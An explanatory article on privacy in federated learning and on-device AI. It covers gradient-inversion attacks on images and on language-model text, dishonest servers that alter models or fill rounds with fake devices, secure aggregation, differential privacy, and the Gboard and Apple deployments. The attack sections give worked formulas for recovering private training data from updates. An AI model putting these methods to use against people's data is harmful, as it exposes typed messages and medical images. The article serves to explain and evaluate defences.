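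The event goes to a language model with 3.8 billion weights, quantised to 4 bits, on the same computer. The model receives the time, the type of event and a label such as "person", and has instructions to add nothing. After about 43 seconds it produces an alert such as "One individual has entered the monitored area." Only this sentence is allowed to leave the device.

The benefits are considerable compared with a camera that stores its footage in the cloud. In March 2021 hackers broke into the systems of Verkada, an American security company, and gained access to some 150,000 customers' cameras, including ones in hospitals and jails. Someone who stole the log of the 2026 system would get a list of sentences instead of video. The operator also couldn't run a new face-recognition program on last year's recordings, because there wouldn't be any. These protections also cover bystanders who never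 agreed to be filmed.

A camera that discards its pictures but keeps a log can still be used to watch people. Suppose it watches an office where one cleaner works at night. The log records when the cleaner arrives and leaves, and the employer knows whose times they are without seeing a face. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues treat the picture as the personal data and argue that discarding it meets the European rule on data minimisation, which limits collection to what is necessary. But a timed record can also be personal data if the employer can connect it with someone, and the rule does not settle whether the employer should be monitoring the cleaner at all.

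The operator also chooses the triggers. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues say that the detection model could easily be replaced with one that recognises more kinds of object, without changing the part that writes the alerts. A model that recognised particular employees would fit just as easily, and the system could then send their names while still discarding every picture.

They also write that the system can't transmit pictures, because none exist by the time it sends anything. That is true of their software, but whoever runs the computer can change it. Their demonstration shows the camera's live picture on a screen beside the event log, so a program on the device can access the frames before the system discards them. A passer-by can't check which version is running.

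Discarding the pictures can also hurt the person being watched. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues acknowledge that the language model occasionally adds plausible details that weren't in the camera's output. If someone is wrongly reported as having taken a suitcase, there is no footage to disprove it.

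## What do devices reveal when they train a shared model?

Federated learning uses an idea like that of the 2026 camera system to train a shared model. Each device sends out only its updates to the model. These updates look like meaningless numbers, but whoever receives them can sometimes work out the words or pictures the device trained on. Researchers disagree about how often this would work in practice.

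### One round of federated learning

Google researchers proposed the method so that phones could improve a shared model with what people type and photograph, without anyone copying that material to a data centre. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe training in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current model. Each device splits its own examples into batches, takes one gradient step per batch, and may go through all its examples several times. It then sends its changed weights back, and the server averages them:

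w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights from device k, n_k is the number of examples on that device, and n is the total across the devices taking part. A device with twice as much data therefore counts twice as much. The server starts the next round with the new model.

Before it replies, a device takes E × n_k / B steps, where E is the number of passes through the data, n_k is the number of examples on the device and B is the batch size. A phone with 200 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 100 steps. McMahan and colleagues called this federated averaging. In the simplest version, federated SGD, each device takes one step on all its examples, so its reply amounts to the gradient. They preferred many local steps because phones upload slowly, and federated averaging reduced the number of rounds 10- to 100-fold. That choice also affects privacy, because a single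 gradient is much easier to decode than the result of 100 steps.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less, and that the server has no reason to keep it after using it. But they added that the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. In a footnote, they warned that with some simple text models, the non-zero entries in the gradient reveal exactly which words a person has typed.

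### How a gradient gives away an example

The leak is easiest to see in a layer that receives the raw input x directly. One row of the layer calculates y = w·x + b, where w is the row's weights and b is an adjustable number called the bias. Let δ be the rate at which the model's error changes as y changes. Raising the weight w_j slightly raises y by x_j times as much, so the gradient for w_j is δ × x_j. Raising b raises y by the same amount, so the gradient for b is δ. The device sends both gradients, and dividing the first by the second gives x_j.

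Suppose the input is three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and δ is −0.4. The gradients for the three weights are −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20, and the gradient for the bias is −0.4. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias gradient gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the original pixel values. The server doesn't need to know the right answer or anything else about the example.

When a device trains on a batch, it averages the gradients over the examples before sending them. If the batch also contains a second picture, with pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 and a δ that is also −0.4, the averaged gradients are −0.2 for each weight and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives 0.5 for every pixel, a flat grey that matches neither picture. In general, the division gives an average of the inputs, weighted by their δs.

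However, a batch doesn't always hide its members. Many networks pass y through a function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever y is negative, so an example with a negative y adds nothing to that row's gradient. If only one example in the batch gives a positive y for some row, the division returns that example exactly. In *All You Need Is Matplotlib*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues used this to extract about 21 photographs perfectly from a batch of 100, in milliseconds. The model had a first layer of 1,000 rows, and nobody had tampered with it. Smaller batches and more rows made extraction easier.

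This shortcut has limited use because most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. The kind of layer described above usually comes near the end of these networks and receives a heavily processed version of the picture.

### Searching for the data

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found a more general method. The attacker has the model and a device's gradient g. They make up a random picture x′ and label y′, run them through the model, and calculate the gradient that these would have produced. The distance between the two gradients is

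D = ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

where L is the model's error. The attacker then adjusts x′ and y′ in small steps to reduce D. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. When D gets close to zero, x′ often looks like the original. Zhu and colleagues recovered some images pixel by pixel and some texts token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word.

In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) reconstructed high-resolution images, even from trained deep networks, by searching for images whose gradients matched the shared gradient in direction, ignoring size. They concluded that averaging gradients over several images or several steps doesn't protect users. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that some attacks of this kind relied on strong assumptions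 about the set-up and became substantially weaker without them.

### Two studies of realistic attacks

Two papers at USENIX Security in August 2025 reached opposite conclusions about gradient leakage attacks, which reconstruct a device's training data from the updates it sends. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared the year before, called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that an attacker could still reconstruct data in realistic conditions. Both studies used images and assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but studies what it receives.

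Much of the disagreement comes from how they tested the effect of local steps:

| | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Everyday objects, 32 by 32 pixels | Slides of lung and colon tissue, 224 by 224 pixels |
| Batch size | 4 or 8 | 16 |
| Local steps | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Attacks | Two leading types of existing attack | A new attack, FEDLEAK, and earlier ones |
| Main test of success | A score for how different two pictures look | Pixel-by-pixel similarity, plus the judgement of three volunteers |

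After one local step, the server can calculate the gradient exactly from the change in the weights. After two, the change is the sum of two gradients, and the device calculated the second with weights that the server never saw. Each further step adds to the error in the server's estimate. In one test by Du and colleagues, the difference between the original and reconstructed images (measured by LPIPS, where 0 means identical) rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. They counted images scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable. When devices used several small batches, the attacks failed as the number of batches grew, even if the attacker knew the training settings.

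Fan and colleagues also found that local steps weakened the attack, but less severely. They measured how similar the reconstructions were to the originals in decibels (PSNR), treating 20 or more as a sign that nearly all the data was recognisable and less than 10 as a sign that nothing useful remained. FEDLEAK's score fell from 18.4 after one step to 13.6 after 12. At 12 steps, the volunteers judged that 20.4% of FEDLEAK's reconstructions clearly showed the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack.

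Those reconstructions had an average LPIPS of 0.34, which Du and colleagues would have counted as failure. The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions. After a dozen steps, most pictures cannot be recovered, but a minority may still be recognisable. For someone whose medical scan is in the data, a one-in-five chance is a serious risk. But the volunteers judged whether two tissue slides had similar content, which is an easier test to pass than recovering a detail that identifies a patient. Du and colleagues found that attacks on photographs of clocks could recover the clock's outline but not the time it showed.

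The groups also disagree about why attacks fail on larger batches. Du and colleagues proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, different batches can produce the same gradient, so no attacker can be sure of the original. They expected attacks to fail in practice on much smaller batches. The attacks they tried worked well only on pictures smaller than 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of fewer than 30.

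Fan and colleagues replied that in realistic cases the gradient contains enough information to recover the training data, and that earlier attacks searched for it badly. One of their small networks had 4.9 million weights, while a batch of 64 handwritten digits had only about 50,000 unknown pixels. FEDLEAK makes the search easier by matching only the largest half of the gradient's entries and by damping steps that would overshoot. When devices took one training step, it recovered recognisable images from batches of 64 pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, and an attack took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics card. This is good evidence that some of the limits Du and colleagues measured came from the attacks they chose.

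The number of steps devices take in practice therefore matters, and the papers make different assumptions about it. Fan and colleagues reviewed published federated learning studies and software and found that the two most common settings were a single step and a single pass through the data. Their simulated devices held 200 pictures each, so one pass took about 12 steps. Du and colleagues assumed that a typical participant has thousands or tens of thousands of examples, which would mean far more steps than either group tested. A hospital with a large archive would be better protected than a clinic with a few hundred scans.

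Attackers can also use prior knowledge, such as an image generator trained on data like the victim's, or statistics about the batch that certain networks calculate during training. Du and colleagues pointed out that participants don't have to share either, and that generators trained on the wrong kind of picture did badly. FEDLEAK uses neither, so withholding them isn't enough to prevent attacks.

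Devices can also alter an update before sending it. In a test with small photographs, Du and colleagues found that rounding each number in the update to 2 bits stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. They were generous to other defences, accepting a loss of up to 30%. Fan and colleagues tried rounding to several sizes, though not to 2 bits. When devices took one training step, rounding was the only defence that blocked FEDLEAK completely, but the resulting model was right only 10% of the time. Taking 12 steps instead of one reduced the attack's score by almost five decibels, while accuracy fell only from about 90% to 85%. Taking more steps looks like the better compromise, although it doesn't remove the risk.

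Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, agreed with Du and colleagues. They attacked current image networks in their standard form, at 224 by 224 pixels. In their main comparison, only one network leaked pictures with any recognisable structure, and those were partial. They argued that many earlier successes depended on simplified networks or on clients running the model in a mode that people don't use for training. Four of the six researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a company that makes federated learning software, so they have an interest in the answer, but anyone can check their argument by repeating the tests.

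Valadi and colleagues were responding partly to a decision by Sweden's privacy regulator. Two Swedish healthcare providers had used federated learning in a pilot project to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The regulator concluded that the weights they exchanged might contain sensitive information that one participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues present this as a useful project lost to a poorly understood risk. However, predicting readmission relies more on patient records than on pictures, so their experiments with pictures don't show that the regulator was wrong.

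### A server that alters the model

In all of these tests, the server sends out a genuine model, but a dishonest server can design one to leak data. Boenisch and colleagues changed the first layer's weights so that most examples gave a negative y, which left more rows with only one contributor. In the same test as before, they extracted 45 of the 100 photographs instead of 21.

*Dealing Doubt*, a survey by Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), describes another design, which adds a layer that sorts pictures by a property such as brightness. Every row measures the brightness of the whole picture, and each has a slightly higher threshold than the one before. Row 5 might respond to all pictures brighter than 0.50, and row 6 to all those brighter than 0.52. Subtracting row 6's gradients from row 5's leaves only the contribution of pictures between the two thresholds. If there is just one, the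 division shown earlier recovers it exactly. A larger batch gives little protection, because the server can add more rows.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argued that attacks altering a shared model to extract training data can't be both highly effective and well hidden. If an attacker adds a layer, standard software compares the weights it receives with the network it expects, and either reports an error or ignores the layer. Altered filters stand out when someone inspects them. SEER, the hardest attack to spot, trains the altered weights together with a secret decoder and can extract a picture from a batch of 512. Wang and Li found that it depends on an older type of network component and on devices taking only one training step. They also built a check that examines a model's weights before a device starts training.

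These checks would help a hospital whose engineers run their own software. They would help phone users less, because the company that runs the server usually also writes the app, and could leave out the check or change the network that the app expects. The server can also behave properly in most rounds and send an altered model only to a few chosen users, as Boenisch and colleagues noted. *ARES* (2026) describes a newer attack by a dishonest server that works on large batches without adding a layer, so a check on the network's structure would miss it, though a check on its weights might catch it.

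### Recovering text

Text is harder to recover than pictures, because an attacker can't turn one word into another by small adjustments. When Suliman and Leith tried the 2019 method on the message "how are you doing", it produced "how are sure cow". However, *DAGER* (2024) exploits another weakness in language models.

A language model turns each token into a list of d numbers. For part of the model's first layer, the gradient is a combination of the lists for the tokens the device trained on. If the device trained on fewer than d tokens, these combinations make up only a small part of all possible lists, and the list for any other token will almost certainly fall outside that part. An attacker who has the gradient can therefore test every token in the vocabulary, at every position, and keep those whose lists fall inside. To put the tokens in order, the attacker extends sentences one token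 at a time and applies the same test to the next layer.

*DAGER* showed that an honest-but-curious server could recover whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, for models including GPT-2 and LLaMa-2. Larger models are more exposed because their larger d lets the attack handle more text. The attack also worked when devices trained only a small add-on to the model (a technique called LoRA), although Du and colleagues had expected that sending only part of an update would severely limit attackers. *MineGrad* (2026) also targets LoRA, while *TIGER* (2026) returns to searching, starting from guesses based on the statistics of public text.

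Until recently, an attacker needed the server's view of one device's update. FEDLEAK, for example, became ineffective when the server could see only the combined update of three devices. In November 2026 Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can sometimes do it with only the combined update. Every participant receives the model before and after each round, w_t and w_t+1. If c devices took part and the learning rate is η, the participant can calculate the average gradient, G = (w_t − w_t+1) / η. They then remove their own contribution:

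R = (cG − G_own) / (c − 1)

The attacker uses R, the average gradient of everyone else, to work out which tokens the others used and build likely sentences. For each sentence, the attacker calculates the gradient it would have produced and checks whether that gradient is present in R. If it is, the attacker subtracts it, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the process. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences exactly, from combined updates with up to four times as many tokens as d. Earlier attacks recovered none in that setting. Every sentence the method reported was genuine.

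The result depends on each device taking a single training step and sending its raw gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues call this federated averaging, but by McMahan and colleagues' definitions it is federated SGD, which is easier to attack. Shrikanth and colleagues also designed their method for one family of language models. The result is still a serious warning for law firms or hospitals that fine-tune a model together, because they might trust the server but not each other.

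### What Google's keyboard could reveal

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has more than 5 billion downloads and was an early application of federated learning. Its next-word model suggests words above the keys. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted this model from the app and tested what an update to it would reveal.

The model's dictionary has 9,502 words, and its last layer has one bias for each. During training, the gradient for a word's bias is negative if the person typed the word and positive if they didn't, as long as the model's predictions are reasonably good. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, had already used the sign of a gradient to find the label of a picture, and here the labels are the words themselves. A training step raises the biases of the typed words and lowers the rest, so the server only has to subtract the old biases from the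 new ones and see which rose. When Suliman and Leith trained the model for one step on "learning online is not so private", the six words in the sentence were the only ones whose biases moved in that direction. (Their printed example has the signs reversed, which doesn't change which words stand out.)

To recover the word order, the attack had the updated model complete sentences using only the words already found, then ranked the results by how much more probable each sentence had become since the update. Word recovery worked well with up to 256 sentences, and neither small batches nor extra passes through the data made much difference, whereas extra steps weaken the image attacks. Sentence recovery improved with more training, up to 1,000 passes. With a single pass it was good only some of the time, after the attack exaggerated the change in the weights.

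Suliman and Leith created the updates themselves from a collection of American text messages, cut into four-word sentences, and didn't intercept anyone's typing. Words outside the dictionary, including many names and slang terms, came out as "unknown", which hides some of the most sensitive parts of a message. The attacker would also have to be Google, or someone with access to its servers. But Suliman and Leith found that most data Google collects about how its apps run carries an Android ID, which Google can commonly link to a person's account. Even an unordered list of words could show that someone has been writing about an illness or a protest.

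*Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, a follow-up by Suliman, Leith and Halimi, examined the traffic from a phone running Gboard. Messages about federated training included details that could identify the device, and the protocol allowed a phone to return some results that the server didn't combine with other users' results. In a separate simulation, combining many users' updates gave little extra protection against word recovery, because the biases in the model's last layer still showed which words the group had typed, though not who had typed them. With those biases removed, the attack became much weaker as more users took part.

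Suliman and colleagues concluded that people who have to trust the server this much could just as well send it their text and trust it to delete the text after training. That argument holds if the company is dishonest, but it is weaker for ordinary mistakes, because an update that ends up in a log by accident has to be decoded before anyone can read the text, while a logged message is readable as it is.

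Google doesn't appear to have replied to either study directly. In May 2023 its researchers announced in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that all of Gboard's next-word neural networks now had differential privacy guarantees, which limit how much one person's data can change a model, and that future neural language models for the keyboard would need them too. A month later, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) described Google's work to add secure aggregation, which lets a server learn only the sum of many updates. Suliman and Leith had written in 2022 that Gboard didn't use it. Secure aggregation prevents their original attack, which needs one person's update, but Gboard users still have to trust Google to run it as described.

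## Can the updates be protected with cryptography and added noise?

Google uses two complementary defences for Gboard. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and differential privacy adds random noise to limit what their sum reveals. Both depend on assumptions about who runs the server and who else is taking part.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Suppose three phones hold the numbers 4, 7 and 1, and a server needs only the total. Each pair of phones first agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't have. One phone in the pair adds the mask to its own number and the other subtracts it. Say the first and second phones agree on 5, the first and third on −2, and the second and third on 3. The phones then send:

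- first phone: 4 + 5 − 2 = 7
- second phone: 7 − 5 + 3 = 5
- third phone: 1 + 2 − 3 = 0

The server receives 7, 5 and 0, which add up to 12. This is the true total because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol for phones. They used whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and picked each mask at random from the whole range, so a masked number on its own gives no information about the original. An update may contain millions of numbers, each needing a mask. Instead of sending all the masks, each pair of phones agrees on one short random seed, and both expand it into the same long list. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, each phone sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without protection.

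Phones often lose their connection partway through. If the third phone disappears after agreeing its masks, the server receives only 7 and 5, which add up to 12. The true total for the two remaining phones is 4 + 7 = 11. The server's total is wrong because it still includes the masks −2 and 3, which the third phone was supposed to cancel. To fix this, Bonawitz and colleagues had every phone split the secret key behind its masks into pieces and give one to each of the others. If a phone drops out, the server can collect enough pieces from the remaining phones to rebuild its key, work out its masks and remove them from the total. A group with too few pieces learns nothing about the key.

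This repair creates a new risk. If the third phone was only slow, its 0 may arrive after the server has rebuilt that phone's masks, and the server can then calculate 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, the number that the phone was hiding. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that the phone had dropped out. Each phone therefore adds a second mask of its own and splits that mask's seed among the other phones too. The others release their pieces of a phone's key if it dropped out, or their pieces of its second seed if it answered, but never both. The phones also sign a list of those still present, so that the server can't tell some phones that a phone has dropped out and others that it answered.

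The server does more work when phones drop out. In a test with 500 phones and 100,000 numbers each, its work took about 2 seconds when every phone finished and 143 seconds when 30% of them dropped out.

### What the total gives away

The protocol reveals only the total, but the total can itself reveal a lot. If the owner of the first phone learns that the total is 12, they know that the other two phones' numbers add up to 8. In a group of two, they would know the other phone's number exactly. Bonawitz and colleagues set minimum group sizes for this reason. For example, if up to a third of the phones secretly work with the server, the protocol can still ensure that the total covers at least a third of all the phones.

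Bonawitz and colleagues accepted that the total may still show which words a large group has typed, though not who typed them. This offers less protection when a word itself identifies one person.

The server's operator can also fill the group with fake participants. If the operator controls the second and third phones, it knows they hold 7 and 1, and can subtract 8 from the total of 12 to get the first phone's 4. Bonawitz and colleagues proposed having an independent system verify the phones' identities to guard against this. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* that an operator could register its fake devices with that system too. They considered the threat realistic because Google researchers had once added 189 fake devices to Gboard's training system for a research project, and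 these took part alongside real users.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can attack a user without fake phones by sending different models to different users in the same round. The target gets the normal model, while everyone else gets one whose weights make the gradient zero whatever data they have. In the example, the three phones would contribute 4, 0 and 0, so the total would be the target's number. The attack works however many users take part, and it doesn't break the cryptography, because the phones still add up their numbers correctly.

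A second version of the attack is harder to notice. The server alters the target's model so that a tiny set of weights, perhaps two among millions, has a non-zero gradient only if the target's data has a property the attacker chose. Other users' models produce zero gradients for those weights and normal gradients for the rest. The attacker can use this for membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the target's data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, recommends checking that every device received the same model.

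### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, let M be a calculation that involves some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

P means probability. When ε is small, every result is almost as likely without the person's data as with it. The δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and for Gboard it is 10^−10, or one in ten billion.

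Randomised response, a technique for surveys on sensitive subjects, is a simple example. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken illegal drugs, and each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Someone who has taken drugs is three times as likely to say yes as someone who hasn't, so e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), and δ = 0. An employer who thought there was a 10% chance that someone had taken drugs would raise that estimate to 25% after learning that they said yes.

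The researcher can still estimate the share of people who have taken drugs. If that share is p, the share who say yes should be about 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say yes, p is about 30%.

This protection reduces accuracy. With 1,000 people, the estimated number of drug users would typically be off by about 27. If people instead gave true answers to a trusted researcher, who added noise once to the total, the error would be only one or two people for the same ε. Adding noise on each device, known as local differential privacy, therefore protects people from whoever collects the data but needs a very large number of participants to give accurate results. Adding noise after summing, known as central differential privacy, is far more accurate but protects people only from those who see the published result.

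Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each device adds a small share of the noise before secure aggregation. The shares add up to enough noise in the total, and the server never sees any individual update.

Repetition weakens all of these. If someone answers the drugs question twice, with fresh randomness each time, two yeses are nine times as likely from a drug user as from anyone else, and ε doubles.

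### Clipping and noising an update

The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change one person could make to the result. A common formula, given in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), uses noise with a standard deviation of at least cΔ/ε, where Δ is that largest change and c² is greater than 2 ln(1.25/δ). Halving ε doubles this minimum standard deviation. But an update has no natural maximum size, so Δ has no upper limit.

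Clipping supplies a maximum. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* describes, each phone shrinks its update if the length exceeds a limit C:

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length)

If the maximum update length, C, is 5, a phone whose update has length 20 multiplies every entry by a quarter, while an update of length 3 is unchanged. The server adds up the updates from at least 6,500 phones, adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 × C = 35 to each weight's total, and divides by the number of phones.

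In a round with 6,500 phones, that leaves noise of about 0.005 on each weight, while a single phone can move the whole average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. The noise hides any one phone's contribution, but not a change that thousands of phones share.

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and users lose some privacy each time their phone takes part. Google's algorithm correlates the noise across rounds so that less of it builds up, and a timer keeps each phone out for a set period after it contributes. The privacy loss of the Spanish next-word model more than halved between two versions, mainly because Google lengthened that period from one day to six.

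### Published values of ε

According to Zhang and colleagues, this Spanish model became Gboard's first with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022. By 2023 Google had trained more than 20 models this way, with ε between 4.49 and 13.69. The guarantee covers everything on one device over a whole training run, but it doesn't cover the privacy lost while engineers tuned the settings or chose the final version.

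Differential privacy had little effect on accuracy. Google compared three next-word models that used it with the neural models they replaced, which did not. Users picked the new models' suggestions 0.39% less often in American English, but 0.18% more often in Brazilian Portuguese and 0.19% more often in Indian English. Training the models on public web pages first helped, because they then needed fewer rounds of training on users' data.

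People who write in less common languages got weaker protection because, with fewer phones, each one has to take part more often. The Portuguese model for Portugal, with about 830,000 devices, had the highest privacy loss (ε = 13.69). Google also measures privacy loss as ρ, which converts to ε for a chosen δ. The ρ for Brazil's model, with about 16.6 million devices, was about a quarter of the ρ for Portugal's.

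In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (September 2026), Daly, Xiao and colleagues reported a new English model for Gboard with a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. By the 2023 conversion, that lowers ε from about 7.5 to about 4. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and how often people corrected words stayed about the same.

Apple adds noise on the device. For keyboard suggestions and search hints, Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 and a limit of two contributions a day. If the 4 applies to each contribution, the privacy loss can reach 8 a day, and it adds up from day to day. Apple published these figures only after outside pressure. A 2017 study, *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, noted that academics and campaigners had asked for them "to no avail".

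In 2025 Apple described a newer method for learning how people use its AI features, which covers users who have agreed to share analytics. To find popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a given phrase. A device may answer truthfully or send a random answer, as in the drugs survey. Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a phrase before Apple can discover it.

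Emails are too long for that method. Apple instead uses a language model to write made-up emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length. It sends the embeddings to devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy vote for the closest match. Apple learns which made-up emails are most typical and can use them to train or test its models. No real email leaves the device, though the emails influence what the models learn. Apple's description gives no ε, so outsiders can't tell how much a single vote reveals.

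| System | Where the noise is added | Published limit | What it covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple keyboard suggestions and search hints | On the device | ε = 4, two contributions a day | Probably one contribution | None published |
| Apple Genmoji and email trends, 2025 | On the device | None published | Not stated | None published |
| Gboard models, 2023 | On a server users must trust | ε = 4.49 to 13.69 | One device, one training run | Suggestions picked 0.39% less to 0.19% more often, in three languages |
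| Gboard English model, 2026 | On a server outsiders can check | ρ = 0.215, or ε of about 4 | One device, one training run | No clear change in typing compared with the previous private model |

These values are high compared with the drugs survey. An ε of 4.49 allows a result to be up to 89 times as likely with someone's data as without it, and an ε of 13.69 allows a ratio of about 880,000. Both are worst-case limits, and real attackers may fall far short of them. But a limit of 880,000 guarantees very little privacy by itself, so the Portuguese users' protection depends mostly on how hard attacks are in practice.

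Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, warns against concluding from this that other methods are better, and argues that complaints about how hard ε is to interpret can push decision-makers towards unsafe alternatives. That is fair, because a method with no ε may leak just as much without anyone having worked out the limit. But the numbers help only if companies publish them with the details. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) points out that it also matters who adds the noise and whether the guarantee covers a person or a single record. A review of deployments, *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025), found that companies disclose too little about their settings. Researchers at Harvard have since launched a public register of deployments, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public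 With New Database*.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy limits what someone can learn about a person from that person's participation, but not what they can infer from other people's data. Suppose a supermarket trains a model on millions of shopping lists, with a very small ε, and the model shows that people who buy a certain combination of products usually have diabetes. The supermarket can then apply the model to a customer whose list was never in the training data and guess whether they have the disease. The model would have learned the same pattern with or without any particular shopper. Differential privacy is meant to allow this, since finding such patterns is the reason for collecting the data.

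Secrets that people share, or type on more than one device, are also less well protected. Gboard's guarantee covers one device, so someone who types about an illness on both a phone and a tablet has roughly twice the ε. The same applies if they discuss it by message with a partner whose phone data is also used in training.

### Reconstructing data despite both defences

Boenisch and colleagues attacked a system that combined secure aggregation with distributed noise by having the server cheat in only a few rounds. They suggested that as few as two or three employees could carry out such an attack, since that is often enough people to approve a change to a company's code.

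To cheat, the server selects one real device and fills the other places in the round with fakes. It sends out a model with weights altered to make the first layer leak its inputs. The fake devices return zeros and add no noise, so the total is the real device's update plus only that device's share of the noise. With 100 devices in a round, that share is about a tenth of the intended amount.

The altered weights also helped the attackers remove the remaining noise. The same picture could appear in up to 70 of the first layer's 1,000 rows, with different noise each time, and averaging the copies made it clearer. The attackers could often recover sentences from film reviews too.

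In a test with 50 devices holding 20 pictures each, the server could separate out about 87% of the target's pictures when all the other devices were fake. With 10 genuine devices, counting the target, that fell to 40%, and with 40 it fell to zero. So secure aggregation protected people when enough of the devices were genuine, but the server chose which devices took part.

These experiments used small pictures and simple networks. In the clearest demonstration, each device added little noise, about 0.01 times the clipping limit. If 6,500 phones shared the noise that Google uses for Gboard, each would add nearly nine times as much relative to the limit, and the demonstration doesn't show how well the attack would work in that setting. It does show that the published ε assumes the other participants are genuine, which a phone's owner can't check.

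Boenisch and colleagues concluded that people should take part only if they trust the server or if their own device adds all the noise they need. The second option makes models much less accurate, so companies have little reason to offer it.

### Servers that outsiders can check

Daly and colleagues describe Google's response, a system that lets outsiders check what the server does. It relies on attestation, the method Apple and Google use to show which software is running on their sealed servers. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the exact programs allowed to process it. A key service inside a trusted execution environment releases the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log, where anyone can read the code and see how it adds noise.

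This addresses the main attacks. Training happens on the server, so the operator doesn't send phones a model and can't give one phone a different version. The operator could still submit fake data, but the approved program adds all the noise itself, so the protection doesn't depend on other phones adding their share.

The new system also reduced the privacy loss, because the program has all the data before it starts and can space out each phone's contributions. With the old system, an English model used some phones up to eight times in 5,000 rounds. The new one used each phone at most three times. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

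The drawback is that phones now upload the training data itself, in encrypted form, instead of an update. A failure would be more serious than before, because someone who broke the trusted hardware could read what people typed. This is also no longer federated learning by the original definition, though Google researchers redefined the term in 2024 around people's control over their data and what others may do with it, wherever the computing takes place.

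Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known weaknesses, and Boenisch and colleagues warned in 2023 that it can leak data through side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory use. The system runs on Intel and AMD chips, which are vulnerable to the TEE.fail attack. Publishing the code helps only if someone competent reads it. Still, the system protects against ordinary mistakes and curious employees much better than a promise does, and Gboard's users previously had no way to verify what the server did.

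### Are updates and models personal data?

European data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified, but not to anonymous data. If updates and trained models counted as anonymous, companies could share them without its restrictions.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that an AI model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous (Opinion 28/2024). Regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract people's data from it, or obtain that data by querying it, using any means they are reasonably likely to use.

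The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a similar position on updates in a 2025 briefing on federated learning. It saw benefits in leaving raw data where it is, but warned that updates can still reveal personal data. The Swedish regulator's caution about the heart-failure project is consistent with this view.

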